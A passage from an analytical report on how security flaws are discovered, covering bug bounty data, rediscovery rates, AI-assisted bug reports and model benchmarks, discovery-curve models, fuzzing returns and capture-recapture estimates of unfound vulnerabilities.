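Knowledge is much harder to buy because the buyer can't see it. The freelancers had certificates and glowing reviews, but five of them still missed both flaws, and years of experience predicted little among the developers. The two freelancers who found something both claimed the OSCP, a certificate with a practical exam, but two people are far too few to show that it made the difference. It seems more useful to ask what a tester has worked on recently and whether it resembles the client's system. A client could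 also plant a flaw or two to see whether the tester notices.

Even a well-chosen tester with good tools will recognise some flaws and miss others, and the reason can be as incidental as an employer's warning emails. Clients can't specify in a contract which flaws a tester will recognise, and, as Happe and Cito warned, testers can't see the gaps in their own results. The most a client can do is reduce the effect of these gaps by relying on more than one person's knowledge.

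## What more people and more varied people add in bug bounties

A bug bounty lets a company draw on the knowledge of hundreds of strangers. The company publishes its rules and the rewards it pays, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The outsiders, who call themselves bug hunters, then search for bugs on their own for as long as they like.

The company's staff combine the results of these separate searches into a single list. They check each report, reject those that are wrong, and mark any that repeat an earlier report as duplicates. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) describe this process at Google in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Most reports there lead to no finding, while a single report can lead to several. Duplicates take up staff time, but they also show how much the hunters' findings overlap.

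The list of reported bugs leaves out failed searches. Someone who spends a week testing a login page and finds nothing doesn't file a report. If a programme receives no reports for three months, its owner can't tell whether 200 people searched without success or everyone left for a programme that pays better. A clean red-team report has the same problem if it doesn't give the number of testers or the hours they worked.

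### Thirty-five programmes on HackerOne

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid by February 2016. Programmes with more hunters had more findings, and the number of findings $B$ grew with the number of hunters $h$ roughly as

$$B \propto h^{1.10}$$

An exponent of 1 would mean a crowd twice as large finds twice as many flaws. With an exponent of 1.10, it finds $2^{1.10} \approx 2.14$ times as many, so the average member of the larger crowd finds about 7% more. This is surprising because as more people search the same system, they should increasingly find flaws that others have already reported.

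Individual results were very uneven. The share of hunters with more than $x$ findings in a programme fell roughly as $x^{-1.63}$, so each doubling of $x$ cut the share by about two-thirds. Each person's yield also had an upper limit.

Hunters had good reason not to stay in one programme. The chance of reaching a $k$-th finding there fell as $k^{-1.85}$, while the total reward for reaching it rose only as $k^{1.40}$. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore fell as $k^{-0.45}$, and by the tenth finding it was about 35% of its starting value. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slowly. Hunters did tend to move on. For every new programme that opened in a month, each existing one received about 1.2 fewer reports that month.

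The weekly number of findings also fell over time, roughly as $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the number of weeks since launch, so week 32 yielded about a quarter as many findings as week 1. Exceptions included Twitter, whose rate stayed almost constant. A slowdown can mean that the remaining flaws are harder to find or that fewer people are looking. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how long anyone searched, so they could not separate the two explanations.

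### Whether the crowd causes the findings

The exponent of 1.10 comes from comparing different programmes, not from following one programme as more people joined. People have more reason to join when a system has many flaws. Maillart and colleagues also found that better-known organisations and those with higher rewards received more reports. The exponent is therefore a correlation, and adding people to a given programme could have a much smaller effect.

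Comparing firms of different sizes can overstate how many more flaws a firm would find by recruiting more hunters. Suppose a small firm has 20 flaws and attracts ten hunters, who find ten of them, while a large firm has 200 flaws and attracts 100 hunters, who find 100. Across the two firms, findings grow in proportion to the number of hunters. But if the small firm recruits ten more hunters like the first ten, and all its flaws are equally hard to find, the newcomers will also find about ten of the 20. About half of these will be duplicates, so the total will rise from 10 to about 15 rather than to 20.

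The study's count of hunters may also hide diminishing returns. Its data came from rewards, so it apparently left out people who found nothing or only duplicates. Their numbers would help show whether a programme was running out of easy flaws. If half of the newcomers to a crowded programme earned nothing, the data would include only the other half.

Chance could explain why the exponent is slightly above 1. A few hunters find far more than the rest, and a large crowd is more likely than a small one to include one of them. The typical large programme would then have more findings per person than the typical small one, even if all programmes drew their hunters from the same pool.

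The study therefore gives little support for promising an owner that doubling the crowd will produce 2.14 times as many findings. It does show that large crowds still found many flaws, although individual members found fewer and fewer.

### Why the crowd can keep going when its members can't

Maillart and colleagues explain this with a theory by Brady and colleagues, in which testers have different mixes of skills and habits, so each tries the software under slightly different conditions. In the table of flaws and testers, a hunter who spends more time on a programme raises some of the probabilities in their column, but flaws they would never recognise stay at zero. A new hunter adds a column, and some of its higher probabilities may be in rows where everyone else has a zero.

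In a programme with 500 flaws, for example, a hunter who can recognise only five of them might find three in the first week, another in the second week and the last after two months. The returns to that person's time fall quickly. Twenty such hunters would find 100 flaws between them if each recognised a different five, but only five if they all recognised the same ones.

In this example, a larger crowd helps only because more people usually bring more variety. The benefit can't last forever, because newcomers will increasingly find flaws that are already on the list. Maillart and colleagues recommend that programmes focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping those who have already done well. This seems sensible, although their data don't test it directly.

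### What higher rewards buy

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme for the first time in about a decade. The maximum for the most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

The number of valid flaws rose from roughly 37 to 50 a month. Wang and colleagues estimated a price elasticity (the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price) of 0.21, so doubling the average payment would bring in only about 20% more flaws. Sridhar and Ng had earlier found a similarly low median elasticity on HackerOne, between 0.1 and 0.2.

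The response was much larger for flaws in the most sensitive systems. Google received about six of these in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after. Regular hunters found more of them than before. The number of newcomers did not clearly rise, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Higher pay seems to have changed who looked for flaws and where they looked more than how many people took part.

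Google launched a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, and the overall rise in flaws found disappears if Cloud flaws are left out. The rise in the most sensitive systems remains, but the numbers are small. Wang and colleagues also could not measure how many flaws Google's software contained at any time, so some of the newly found flaws may have been in new code.

Elasticity can be low even when hunters care a lot about money, because they may have few spare hours to work when bounties rise. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues) surveyed 159 hunters, who rated rewards and the chance to learn as the most important benefits. When choosing between programmes, they cared most about scope, partly because it affects their chances of finding something.

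An owner can't assume that a system has few flaws because its bug bounty programme receives few reports. Before July 2024, outsiders reported a flaw in Google's most sensitive systems about once every three months. The rate rose tenfold once Google paid more, so the earlier low rate probably didn't mean that few such flaws existed.

### What outsiders find that staff do not

The best public evidence on how outsiders differ from a company's own testers comes from security reports for web browsers. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed about 25,000 valid reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,000 for Firefox. Outsiders filed just under half of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

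In Chromium, internal reports most often concerned code that reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. Outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the first type of flaw, but outsiders found the most flaws in the code that handles the structure of web pages, and insiders found the most in the component that speeds up JavaScript.

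"Internal" is a misleading label here because much of the internal work is automated. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Chromium, separated automated reports from human ones and found that software had filed 7,505 of the 11,632 internal reports. Most came from a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many generated inputs and checks for failures. A simple comparison of insiders with outsiders is therefore partly a comparison of machines with people.

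The differences remained when Sivagnanam and colleagues looked only at reports from human staff and only at public releases. Out-of-bounds memory errors made up 43% of the staff's reports and 22% of the outsiders', and outsiders reported more user-interface flaws. The two studies differ on which group finds more severe flaws.

This is good evidence that outsiders look in different places, but it doesn't prove that staff would have missed the flaws outsiders found. Staff might have found them a month later. Wang and colleagues also leave this question open for Google.

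A crowd of bounty hunters can also differ from the attackers it is meant to anticipate. Atefi and colleagues identified 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. These most often affected a component that outsiders rarely reported on, although 18 flaws are too few to conclude much about attackers in general.

### How often two people find the same flaw

If independent searches rarely find the same flaws, many flaws may remain undiscovered (a later section explains the mathematics). Estimates of the rediscovery rate, the share of known flaws that a second party finds independently, vary widely.

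Schneier (2017), in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, summarises his study with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris, which covered more than 4,300 flaws, including many in Chrome and Android. Ablon and Bogart, at the research organisation RAND, studied about 200 exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) that their owners had kept secret. The browser studies counted duplicate reports.

| Study | Flaws | Share rediscovered |
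|---|---|---|
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | Several vendors' products | 15% to 20% within a year |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret exploits | About 6% within a year |
| Sivagnanam and colleagues | Chromium | About 10% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, public releases | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, development versions | 4.3% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, public releases | 9.3% |
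| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, development versions | 12.4% |

Time explains some of the spread in rediscovery rates. In the study by Herr, Schneier and Morris, the rate for Android rose from 13.9% after 60 days to 20% after 90 days. When developers fix a flaw quickly, a second person has little chance to find it. Chromium's developers took an average of 12 days to fix flaws in development versions and 81 days in public releases. Firefox's developers took 103 days in development versions and 74 days in public releases. In both browsers, the rediscovery rate was higher where flaws stayed open longer.

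Atefi and colleagues accounted for this by looking at flaws still open in a given week. On that measure, people rediscovered flaws less often in public releases, even though more hunters were searching them. Atefi and colleagues infer that earlier testing had removed many of the easy flaws. Most rediscoveries came in the first few days after the original report, and flaws that weren't rediscovered early could stay hidden for a long time. This pattern is consistent with a small number of easy flaws and a larger number of hard ones.

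The studies also covered very different flaws. Skilled teams had chosen the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's study for secret use, and such teams probably prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. If a rival team found one of these flaws and also kept it secret, nobody could count the rediscovery. Browser makers have many bug hunters and keep public records of duplicate reports, so more rediscoveries become known.

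Even those records are incomplete, because duplicates usually earn nothing and hunters who suspect that someone has already reported a flaw may not report it themselves. The duplicate rate also depends on whether reports or flaws are counted. About 15% of valid Chromium reports were duplicates, but the share of flaws with at least one duplicate was lower because some flaws had several.

None of these rates measures an individual tester's chance of finding a given flaw. In Chromium's public releases, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws over the years, but fewer than one flaw in ten was found by more than one person. Most of those people never looked at most of the code, but the figure still suggests that any one person's chance of finding a typical flaw was tiny.

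### AI-written reports in 2026

By early 2026, AI had made it easy to write a convincing report without finding a flaw. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data transfer tool curl, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of January. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

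By April 2026, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl had stopped receiving junk reports, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI help, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, as Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

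Ending the payments probably discouraged people who had been submitting whatever a chatbot produced. But maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, so better AI tools probably mattered too. Google, however, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty in October after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

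Good reports can overwhelm a programme as well. HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty in April because recipients could not sort and fix reports as fast as they came in, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). When staff can't keep up, the number of confirmed flaws depends on how many reports they have time to check. A paused programme receives no reports, however insecure the software is.

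### Many people using the same models

AI tools have also made duplicates more common. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" in a post quoted in TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Under new Linux documentation, people should report AI-found bugs in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Stenberg also noticed very detailed duplicates at curl.

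Two people who run the same model won't always get the same results. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 real flaws, running each model four times with the same settings. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it did so in only some of the four runs. Four runs together found 12 to 20 more flaws than one run, depending on the model.

Mixing models helped slightly more than rerunning the best one. Four runs of the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one run from each of the four best models would find 68 on average. Most of the gain over a single run therefore came from trying again. When briefed on the code, all ten models together still missed 11 flaws over four runs each, nine of them in programs written in C.

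The real blind spots are probably larger than the test shows. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, a company whose AI system had found all 95 flaws, so the test contains no flaws that only a person has found. They also told the models which files to examine. Stronger models, though, would presumably have missed fewer of the 95.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people on ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. They collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months, then asked ten models to search the code as it was before the fixes. No model found more than 21% of these bugs. Most of the models' other findings were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed.

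Models from different companies tended to find the same kinds of bugs. They reported more local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some permitted input. Among bugs of the same type, repeated runs of one model typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. This suggests that switching to another company's model adds less variety than bringing in a person. It doesn't prove that human bug hunters would find what the models missed, because maintainers often fix what users complain about.

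A hundred people who give the same model the same instructions are therefore more like one hunter making a hundred attempts than a hundred different hunters. People can restore some variety by choosing unusual targets, writing their own instructions or building different software around the model. On the university network, for example, GPT-5 did much better in ARTEMIS than in CyAgent.

If 20 people with different skills all report the same flaw and nothing else, that is some evidence that few easy flaws remain. But if all 20 ran the same tool, the duplicates mainly show that the tool finds this flaw easily, and the system's owner learns little about flaws the tool can't recognise.

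## How discoveries fall off as testing effort grows

A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for how many flaws people will have found in a system after a given amount of time or effort. Analysts fit it to past findings, then extend the curve to estimate how many flaws will turn up next and how many are left. Most of these models come from reliability engineering, where they describe ordinary software failures.

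### Fitting three curves to the same six months

The Goel-Okumoto model is one of the simplest. It assumes that a program starts with $N$ flaws, all equally easy to find, that testers keep up a steady effort, and that repairs never introduce new flaws. The rate of discovery is then proportional to the number of flaws left, and the expected total after time $t$ is

$$M(t) = N\left(1 - e^{-bt}\right)$$

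where $b$ is the rate at which testers find any one remaining flaw.

The Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic model, named after its two developers, allows for a slow start. The Register (2006) described research that used an S-shaped curve of this kind, on the grounds that few people have a newly released program and few know much about it. If $\Omega$ is the number of flaws found so far and $B$ is the number that people will eventually find, then

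$$\frac{d\Omega}{dt} = A\,\Omega\,(B - \Omega), \qquad \Omega(t) = \frac{B}{1 + BC e^{-ABt}}$$

The discovery rate rises with $\Omega$, the number of vulnerabilities already found, which serves as a proxy for how popular and familiar the program has become. The rate also depends on the number left to find, $B - \Omega$, so discoveries slow down as that number shrinks. The constant $A$ scales the rate, and $C$ sets the starting point. Like Goel-Okumoto, the model assumes that the total, $B$, is fixed.

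Suppose testers find 12, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3 new flaws in a program over six months, 41 in all. Fitting each curve by least squares gives $N = 55$ and $b = 0.23$ for Goel-Okumoto, and $B = 44$, $A = 0.0158$ and $C = 0.115$ for Alhazmi-Malaiya. The table adds a logarithmic curve, $31.75 \ln(1 + 0.45t)$, which rises more and more slowly but never levels off.

| Month | Actual total | Alhazmi-Malaiya | Goel-Okumoto | Logarithmic |
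|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 33 | 33.4 | 33.1 | 32.7 |
| 5 | 38 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 37.4 |
| 6 | 41 | 40.8 | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| 12 | Not yet known | 44.0 | 51.5 | 58.9 |
| Eventually | Unknown | 44 | 55 | No limit |

All three curves match the data to within one flaw in each of the six months. But one implies that three flaws remain, another implies 14, and the third implies no limit. The Alhazmi-Malaiya curve fits as well as the others, though one could object that it implies people knew of about seven flaws before testing began. Another six months of testing would probably show which curve fits best, if the testers kept working in the same way, but the owner may need to decide before then whether to stop.

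### Whether finding flaws uses them up

All three curves flatten because testers use up the flaws, or at least the easy ones. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this depletion in a US government index of published vulnerabilities and found little sign of it.

Rescorla studied four operating systems, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, each with between 39 and 111 known flaws. None showed a statistically significant decline in discoveries as it aged. Rescorla could not fit an exponential curve to the Windows data because they were so irregular. He also grouped flaws from a larger set of programs by the year each flaw first appeared in released software. Among the groups for 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

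Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a downward trend in discoveries, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. But pooling exaggerates the decline, since a program released in 2000 could not yet have had any five-year-old flaws when Rescorla collected the data in 2003. Discoveries of severe flaws did not decline any faster than discoveries of the rest.

Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The rate trended downward for three of the four operating systems, but the samples were too small to tell a modest decline from chance. The index also did not reliably record which old versions a flaw affected.

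Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tried to fix that problem. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritised security, and searched its old source code by hand to date each flaw. Of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The old flaws ran out slowly, though, and half of those eventually reported went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

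Ozment and Schechter had the same trouble choosing a curve. When they split the reports into eight periods, the uncertainty was so large that an exponential curve, an S-shaped curve or a straight line could have fitted. They tried seven models on the gaps between reports, and only a logarithmic one passed their tests of fit and prediction. In that model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42. They also used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, but that percentage is hard to interpret because a logarithmic curve has no final total.

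The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, but Rescorla had less than three years of data on Red Hat 7.0 and a little over three on FreeBSD 4.0. He could easily have missed a decline as slow as OpenBSD's.

More seriously, neither study measured effort. Reports of old flaws would also have halved if half as many people had been looking. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, analysed a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that properties outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than its quality does. This makes it risky to treat any fall in reports as a measure of security.

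*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. In both products, later releases had fewer known flaws per line of code, but newly written code was not consistently safer than older code. People have also had less time to find the flaws in recent releases. About a tenth of the OpenBSD flaws went unpatched for more than seven years, so the number of known flaws in recent releases will probably rise.

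Overall, the evidence favours slow depletion of flaws in old code, at least where developers work hard to remove them, while new code keeps adding more. Rescorla suggested that one reason depletion might be hard to see is that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while a large pool of others remains almost entirely undiscovered.

### Why the last flaws take so long

Some flaws, like the TinyPilot flaw on the university network, are much easier to find than others. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out how these differences affect a long series of tests.

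Let $E_i$ be the chance that a random test triggers flaw $i$, and suppose that developers repair each flaw as soon as a test triggers it. The chance that flaw $i$ survives $t$ tests is about $e^{-E_i t}$. For the next test to fail because of flaw $i$, the flaw must have survived and the test must trigger it. Adding up all the flaws gives the failure rate after $t$ tests:

$$E(t) = \sum_i E_i\, e^{-E_i t}$$

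After 1,000 tests, a flaw that one test in 100 would trigger is almost certainly gone. A flaw that one test in 100,000 would trigger is almost certainly still there, but the next test is very unlikely to trigger it. Most failures at this stage therefore come from flaws that about one test in 1,000 would trigger. After 10,000 tests, most come from flaws that about one test in 10,000 would trigger.

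Now suppose that the flaws are spread evenly across these bands, with as many between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Mathematically, the number of flaws with a trigger chance near $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $k/\varepsilon$ for some constant $k$. The sum becomes an integral:

$$E(t) \approx \int_0^\infty \varepsilon \cdot \frac{k}{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon t}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{k}{t}$$

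If each tenfold band holds 23 flaws, $k$ is about 10 (23 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). After 1,000 tests, about one test in 100 still fails, and after 10,000 tests, about one in 1,000 does. Each tenfold increase in testing uncovers another 23 flaws.

Testing lowers the failure rate much faster if all the flaws are equally likely to be triggered. If one test in 1,000 would trigger each flaw, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tests would cut the failure rate by a factor of about 8,000 instead of ten.

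The $1/t$ result depends on the spread, and Brady and colleagues give two reasons to expect it in large programs. First, they use a more general argument, borrowed from thermodynamics, to conclude that the failure rate can never exceed $k/t$ and stays close to that limit over a wide range. Second, measurements of commercial software that Adams published in 1984 roughly match an even spread among the harder flaws, though not among the easiest ones. The rule must eventually fail because a real program has a finite number of flaws, but testers of a large program are unlikely to reach that point. Weekly findings in the HackerOne bounty programmes fell even more slowly than the rule predicts, although hunters were also joining and leaving.

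Demonstrating reliability therefore takes a lot of testing. After $t$ hours of testing, the average time between failures is about $t/k$, so software that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing, and $k$ times as much if $k$ is greater than 1. The same reasoning applies to security flaws alone, as long as there are enough of them for useful statistics.

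### One attacker against ten million hours

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson used similar reasoning to argue that attackers have an advantage over defenders. In his example, a large product has 1,000,000 bugs, and finding any particular one takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. An attacker with a day job can test for 1,000 hours a year. The defenders, who have government money and many experts, manage 10,000,000 hours a year.

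The expected number of bugs found in a year is the number of bugs multiplied by the hours of testing and divided by the hours needed per bug:

$$\text{Attacker: } \frac{10^6 \times 10^3}{10^9} = 1 \qquad \text{Defenders: } \frac{10^6 \times 10^7}{10^9} = 10{,}000$$

The defenders find 10,000 times as many bugs as the attacker, but that is only 1% of the total, so the chance that they have found the attacker's bug is also about 1%. Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times too high for the stated assumptions. Anderson also writes that the defenders will have found the attacker's bug after ten years, but under the same assumptions the chance is only about 10%. By then the attacker will have about ten bugs, and the defenders will probably know of only one of them.

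The corrected numbers make Anderson's argument stronger. The defenders would need about 69 years for an even chance of finding one particular bug.

Anderson considers several things that might help the defenders. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 helpers to expect to find one useful bug a year, which is still far less effort than the defenders put in. A single change, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs at once. Developers could also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough to search thoroughly, but Anderson doubts that software companies would accept the inconvenience.

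The most important assumption is that every bug is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that the difficulty varies as Brady and colleagues describe, and that the attacker searches the same way the defenders do. After 10,000,000 hours of testing and repair, the attacker can expect to find only $k/10{,}000$ flaws in 1,000 hours. With $k = 10$, an attacker who works 1,000 hours a year would find one flaw every thousand years, because the defenders have already fixed the easy flaws that the attacker would have found first.

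Anderson's conclusion therefore requires either a huge number of equally obscure flaws or an attacker who looks where the defenders have not. The second seems quite likely in practice. Brady and colleagues point out that a team can drive down the failure rate in the parts it tests while learning almost nothing about the rest. In their experience, a team's rate of discovery soon drops, but another tester who takes over the "tested" software often finds several important bugs quickly. They suggest having different testers work at the same time instead of one after another, since each will then find bugs more often.

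### Adding machines

Researchers can measure these diminishing returns directly in fuzzing, because they can control the effort. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that a team with twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time. But to keep adding the same number of new flaws without taking more time, the team has to keep multiplying the number of machines.

If, as in the earlier example, each tenfold increase in testing uncovers 23 more flaws and renting a machine for a month costs $100, going from one machine to ten costs another $900 and uncovers 23 more flaws. The next 23 cost another $9,000, and the 23 after that cost another $90,000. Reid (2020), summarising the paper, quotes its comparison with collecting baseball cards, where each new card is harder to get than the last.

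The evidence comes from almost 300 open-source programs, two fuzzers and more than four years of processor time, and Böhme and Falk supported it with simulations. They studied what happens when a team runs more copies of the same fuzzer, but a better fuzzer could find flaws that the old one would have needed thousands of machines to find.

Software that keeps changing follows a different pattern, in which discoveries fall off quickly and then nearly level out. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers 878 projects on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software in short sessions, usually once a day. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and 20% in the second. The share first dropped below 5% in session 26 and hardly fell after that, with a median of 2.19% over more than 2,000 further sessions. At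 that rate, daily fuzzing of an average project finds a bug in about eight sessions a year.

If the projects' code had not changed, the $1/t$ rule would have predicted a much lower rate after several years. Developers were probably introducing new bugs as fast as the fuzzers found existing ones. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhu and colleagues in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing. These figures include ordinary crashes as well as vulnerabilities, so the rate for security flaws alone would be lower.

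Discovery is also uneven within a single project, which averages over hundreds of projects don't show. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs and found long slow periods broken by sudden spikes. A developer who stopped fuzzing during a slow period could easily miss the next spike.

### When the method runs out before the flaws

The curve of cumulative findings can flatten because few flaws are left or because the testers have found nearly everything they can with their method, and the count looks the same in both cases.

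Fuzzing provides clear examples of a method that has stopped finding new bugs. Sometimes a fuzzer hits one bug so often that it can't test the code beyond it. Ding and Le Goues report that OSS-Fuzz classified 11% of the bugs it checked for this problem as blockers. In other cases the obstacle is the fuzz driver, the code that passes generated inputs to the program. In a study summarised by Shirai and colleagues, Gao and colleagues examined why fuzzers stop reaching new code and traced 61.7% of the obstacles to the driver's design. Rewriting the driver could lead to new discoveries in a program that had seemed clean.

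It therefore helps to know how much of the program the tests run. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the code grew steadily over 2,247 daily measurements, but the number of lines the fuzzer ran hardly changed. If the fuzzer stopped finding new bugs there, that would be little evidence that the added code had none. Across the projects that Shirai and colleagues studied, the fuzzer had reached additional lines in 52% of the sessions that found a bug, but in only 21% of the other sessions. Some of this difference is probably because new code both introduces bugs and changes the measurements.

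Human testers can also run out of new findings with one method and then find more with another. Suppose a team runs a scanner on a website for three weeks and finds 20 new flaws in the first week, 5 in the second and 1 in the third. In the fourth week, the team tests by hand and finds 15 more. A curve based only on time would have predicted almost no new flaws that week.

Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues, in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, tried to solve this problem by recording the time spent on each activity. They tested Juice Shop, a practice website full of deliberate flaws, with several tools and techniques, and fitted a model in which the number of discoveries depends on how much of each activity the testers did. The model predicted later discoveries better than the Alhazmi-Malaiya model and fitted the data better, even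 after a penalty for its extra constants.

This is one experiment on a site built to be broken into, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the approach seems sensible, and a client could get some of the benefit just by asking testers to list their findings by method and date. Such a model can show that the scanner has stopped producing findings while manual testing has not, but it can't estimate what an untried method would find.

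Across the industry, new targets and new methods have ended periods when the number of reported vulnerabilities was flat. The Register noted in 2006 that the yearly count had levelled off until flaws in web applications pushed it up in 2005. The rise in 2026 was much larger. The technology outlet Clubic reported that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

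The count does not show how many of these flaws already existed in 2025. Some must be in code that people or AI systems wrote in 2026, and some of the increase may come from more thorough reporting. AI also gives testers both more hours of searching and new ways to search, and a yearly total can't separate the two effects. But if VulnCheck is right, the number of flaws recorded in 2025 depended at least as much on the limits of that year's testers and tools as on how many flaws existed.

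## Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Discovery curves use the order in which findings arrive, while capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from how often independent searches find the same members. If two testers search a system separately and report mostly the same flaws, there are probably few others that they could find, but if their lists barely overlap, there are probably many more. Biologists use the method to count animals, and Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested using it on vulnerabilities.

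Geer wanted to answer Bruce Schneier's question of whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes a noticeable difference if a program has six, but almost none if it has 6,000. Geer thought the most straightforward first step was to compare the results of three or more independent penetration tests of the same target. At the time, Geer knew of nobody who had tried this on undiscovered vulnerabilities.

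### Two ways to count frogs

To estimate how many frogs live in a pond, a biologist catches $n_1$ frogs, marks them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches $n_2$ frogs, and $m$ of them have a mark. If marked frogs are as common in the second catch as in the whole pond, then $m/n_2 = n_1/N$, and the number of frogs is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In Geer's example, the catches are 41 and 62 frogs, six of the second catch have a mark, and the estimate is 424. This formula tends to give too high a number when $m$ is small, and it gives no answer when $m$ is zero. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

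$$N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

It puts the number of frogs at 377.

With flaws, the first tester's list takes the place of the marks. In the clinic example, testers A and B each reported two flaws and had one in common, so the first formula gives 4 and Chapman's gives 3.5. The system had five flaws, but one was on a server outside the agreed scope. The overlap between A and B could not have revealed that flaw, because capture-recapture only counts flaws that the testers had some chance of finding.

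The removal method doesn't need marks. The biologist hunts twice for the same length of time and keeps the frogs from the first hunt out of the pond. Suppose each hunt catches the same fraction $p$ of the frogs that are there. Then $n_1 = pN$ and $n_2 = p(N - n_1)$, so $n_2/n_1 = 1 - p$, and

$$N = \frac{n_1}{p} = \frac{n_1^2}{n_1 - n_2}$$

Catches of 78 and 57 frogs give about 290.

This method suits software because developers remove flaws by fixing them. Geer suggested using Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD as an example. The study counted 58 reports of old flaws in its first half and 28 in its second. If people searched equally hard in both halves, there were $58^2/(58-28) \approx 112$ flaws at the start and about 26 left at the end.

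The formula also assumes that the remaining flaws are as easy to find as the first ones. It would have predicted 36 flaws in total from the first two months of the invented series in the previous section (12 flaws, then 8), but the testers had found 41 by the sixth month. If the second catch is as large as the first, the formula gives no estimate. Geer thought that a steady stream of patches might be a case of this, with flaws so dense that removing some barely reduces the number left.

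### Easy flaws and hard ones

The two-sample formula has a similar weakness. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each tester has a 90% chance of finding any one of the 20 easy flaws and a 5% chance of finding any one of the 80 hard ones. Two testers working separately would each find about 22 flaws, 18 easy and 4 hard, and they would have about 16.4 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is $22 \times 22/16.4 \approx 30$. Together the testers would have found about 28, so their client would conclude that about two flaws remained when the real number was about 72.

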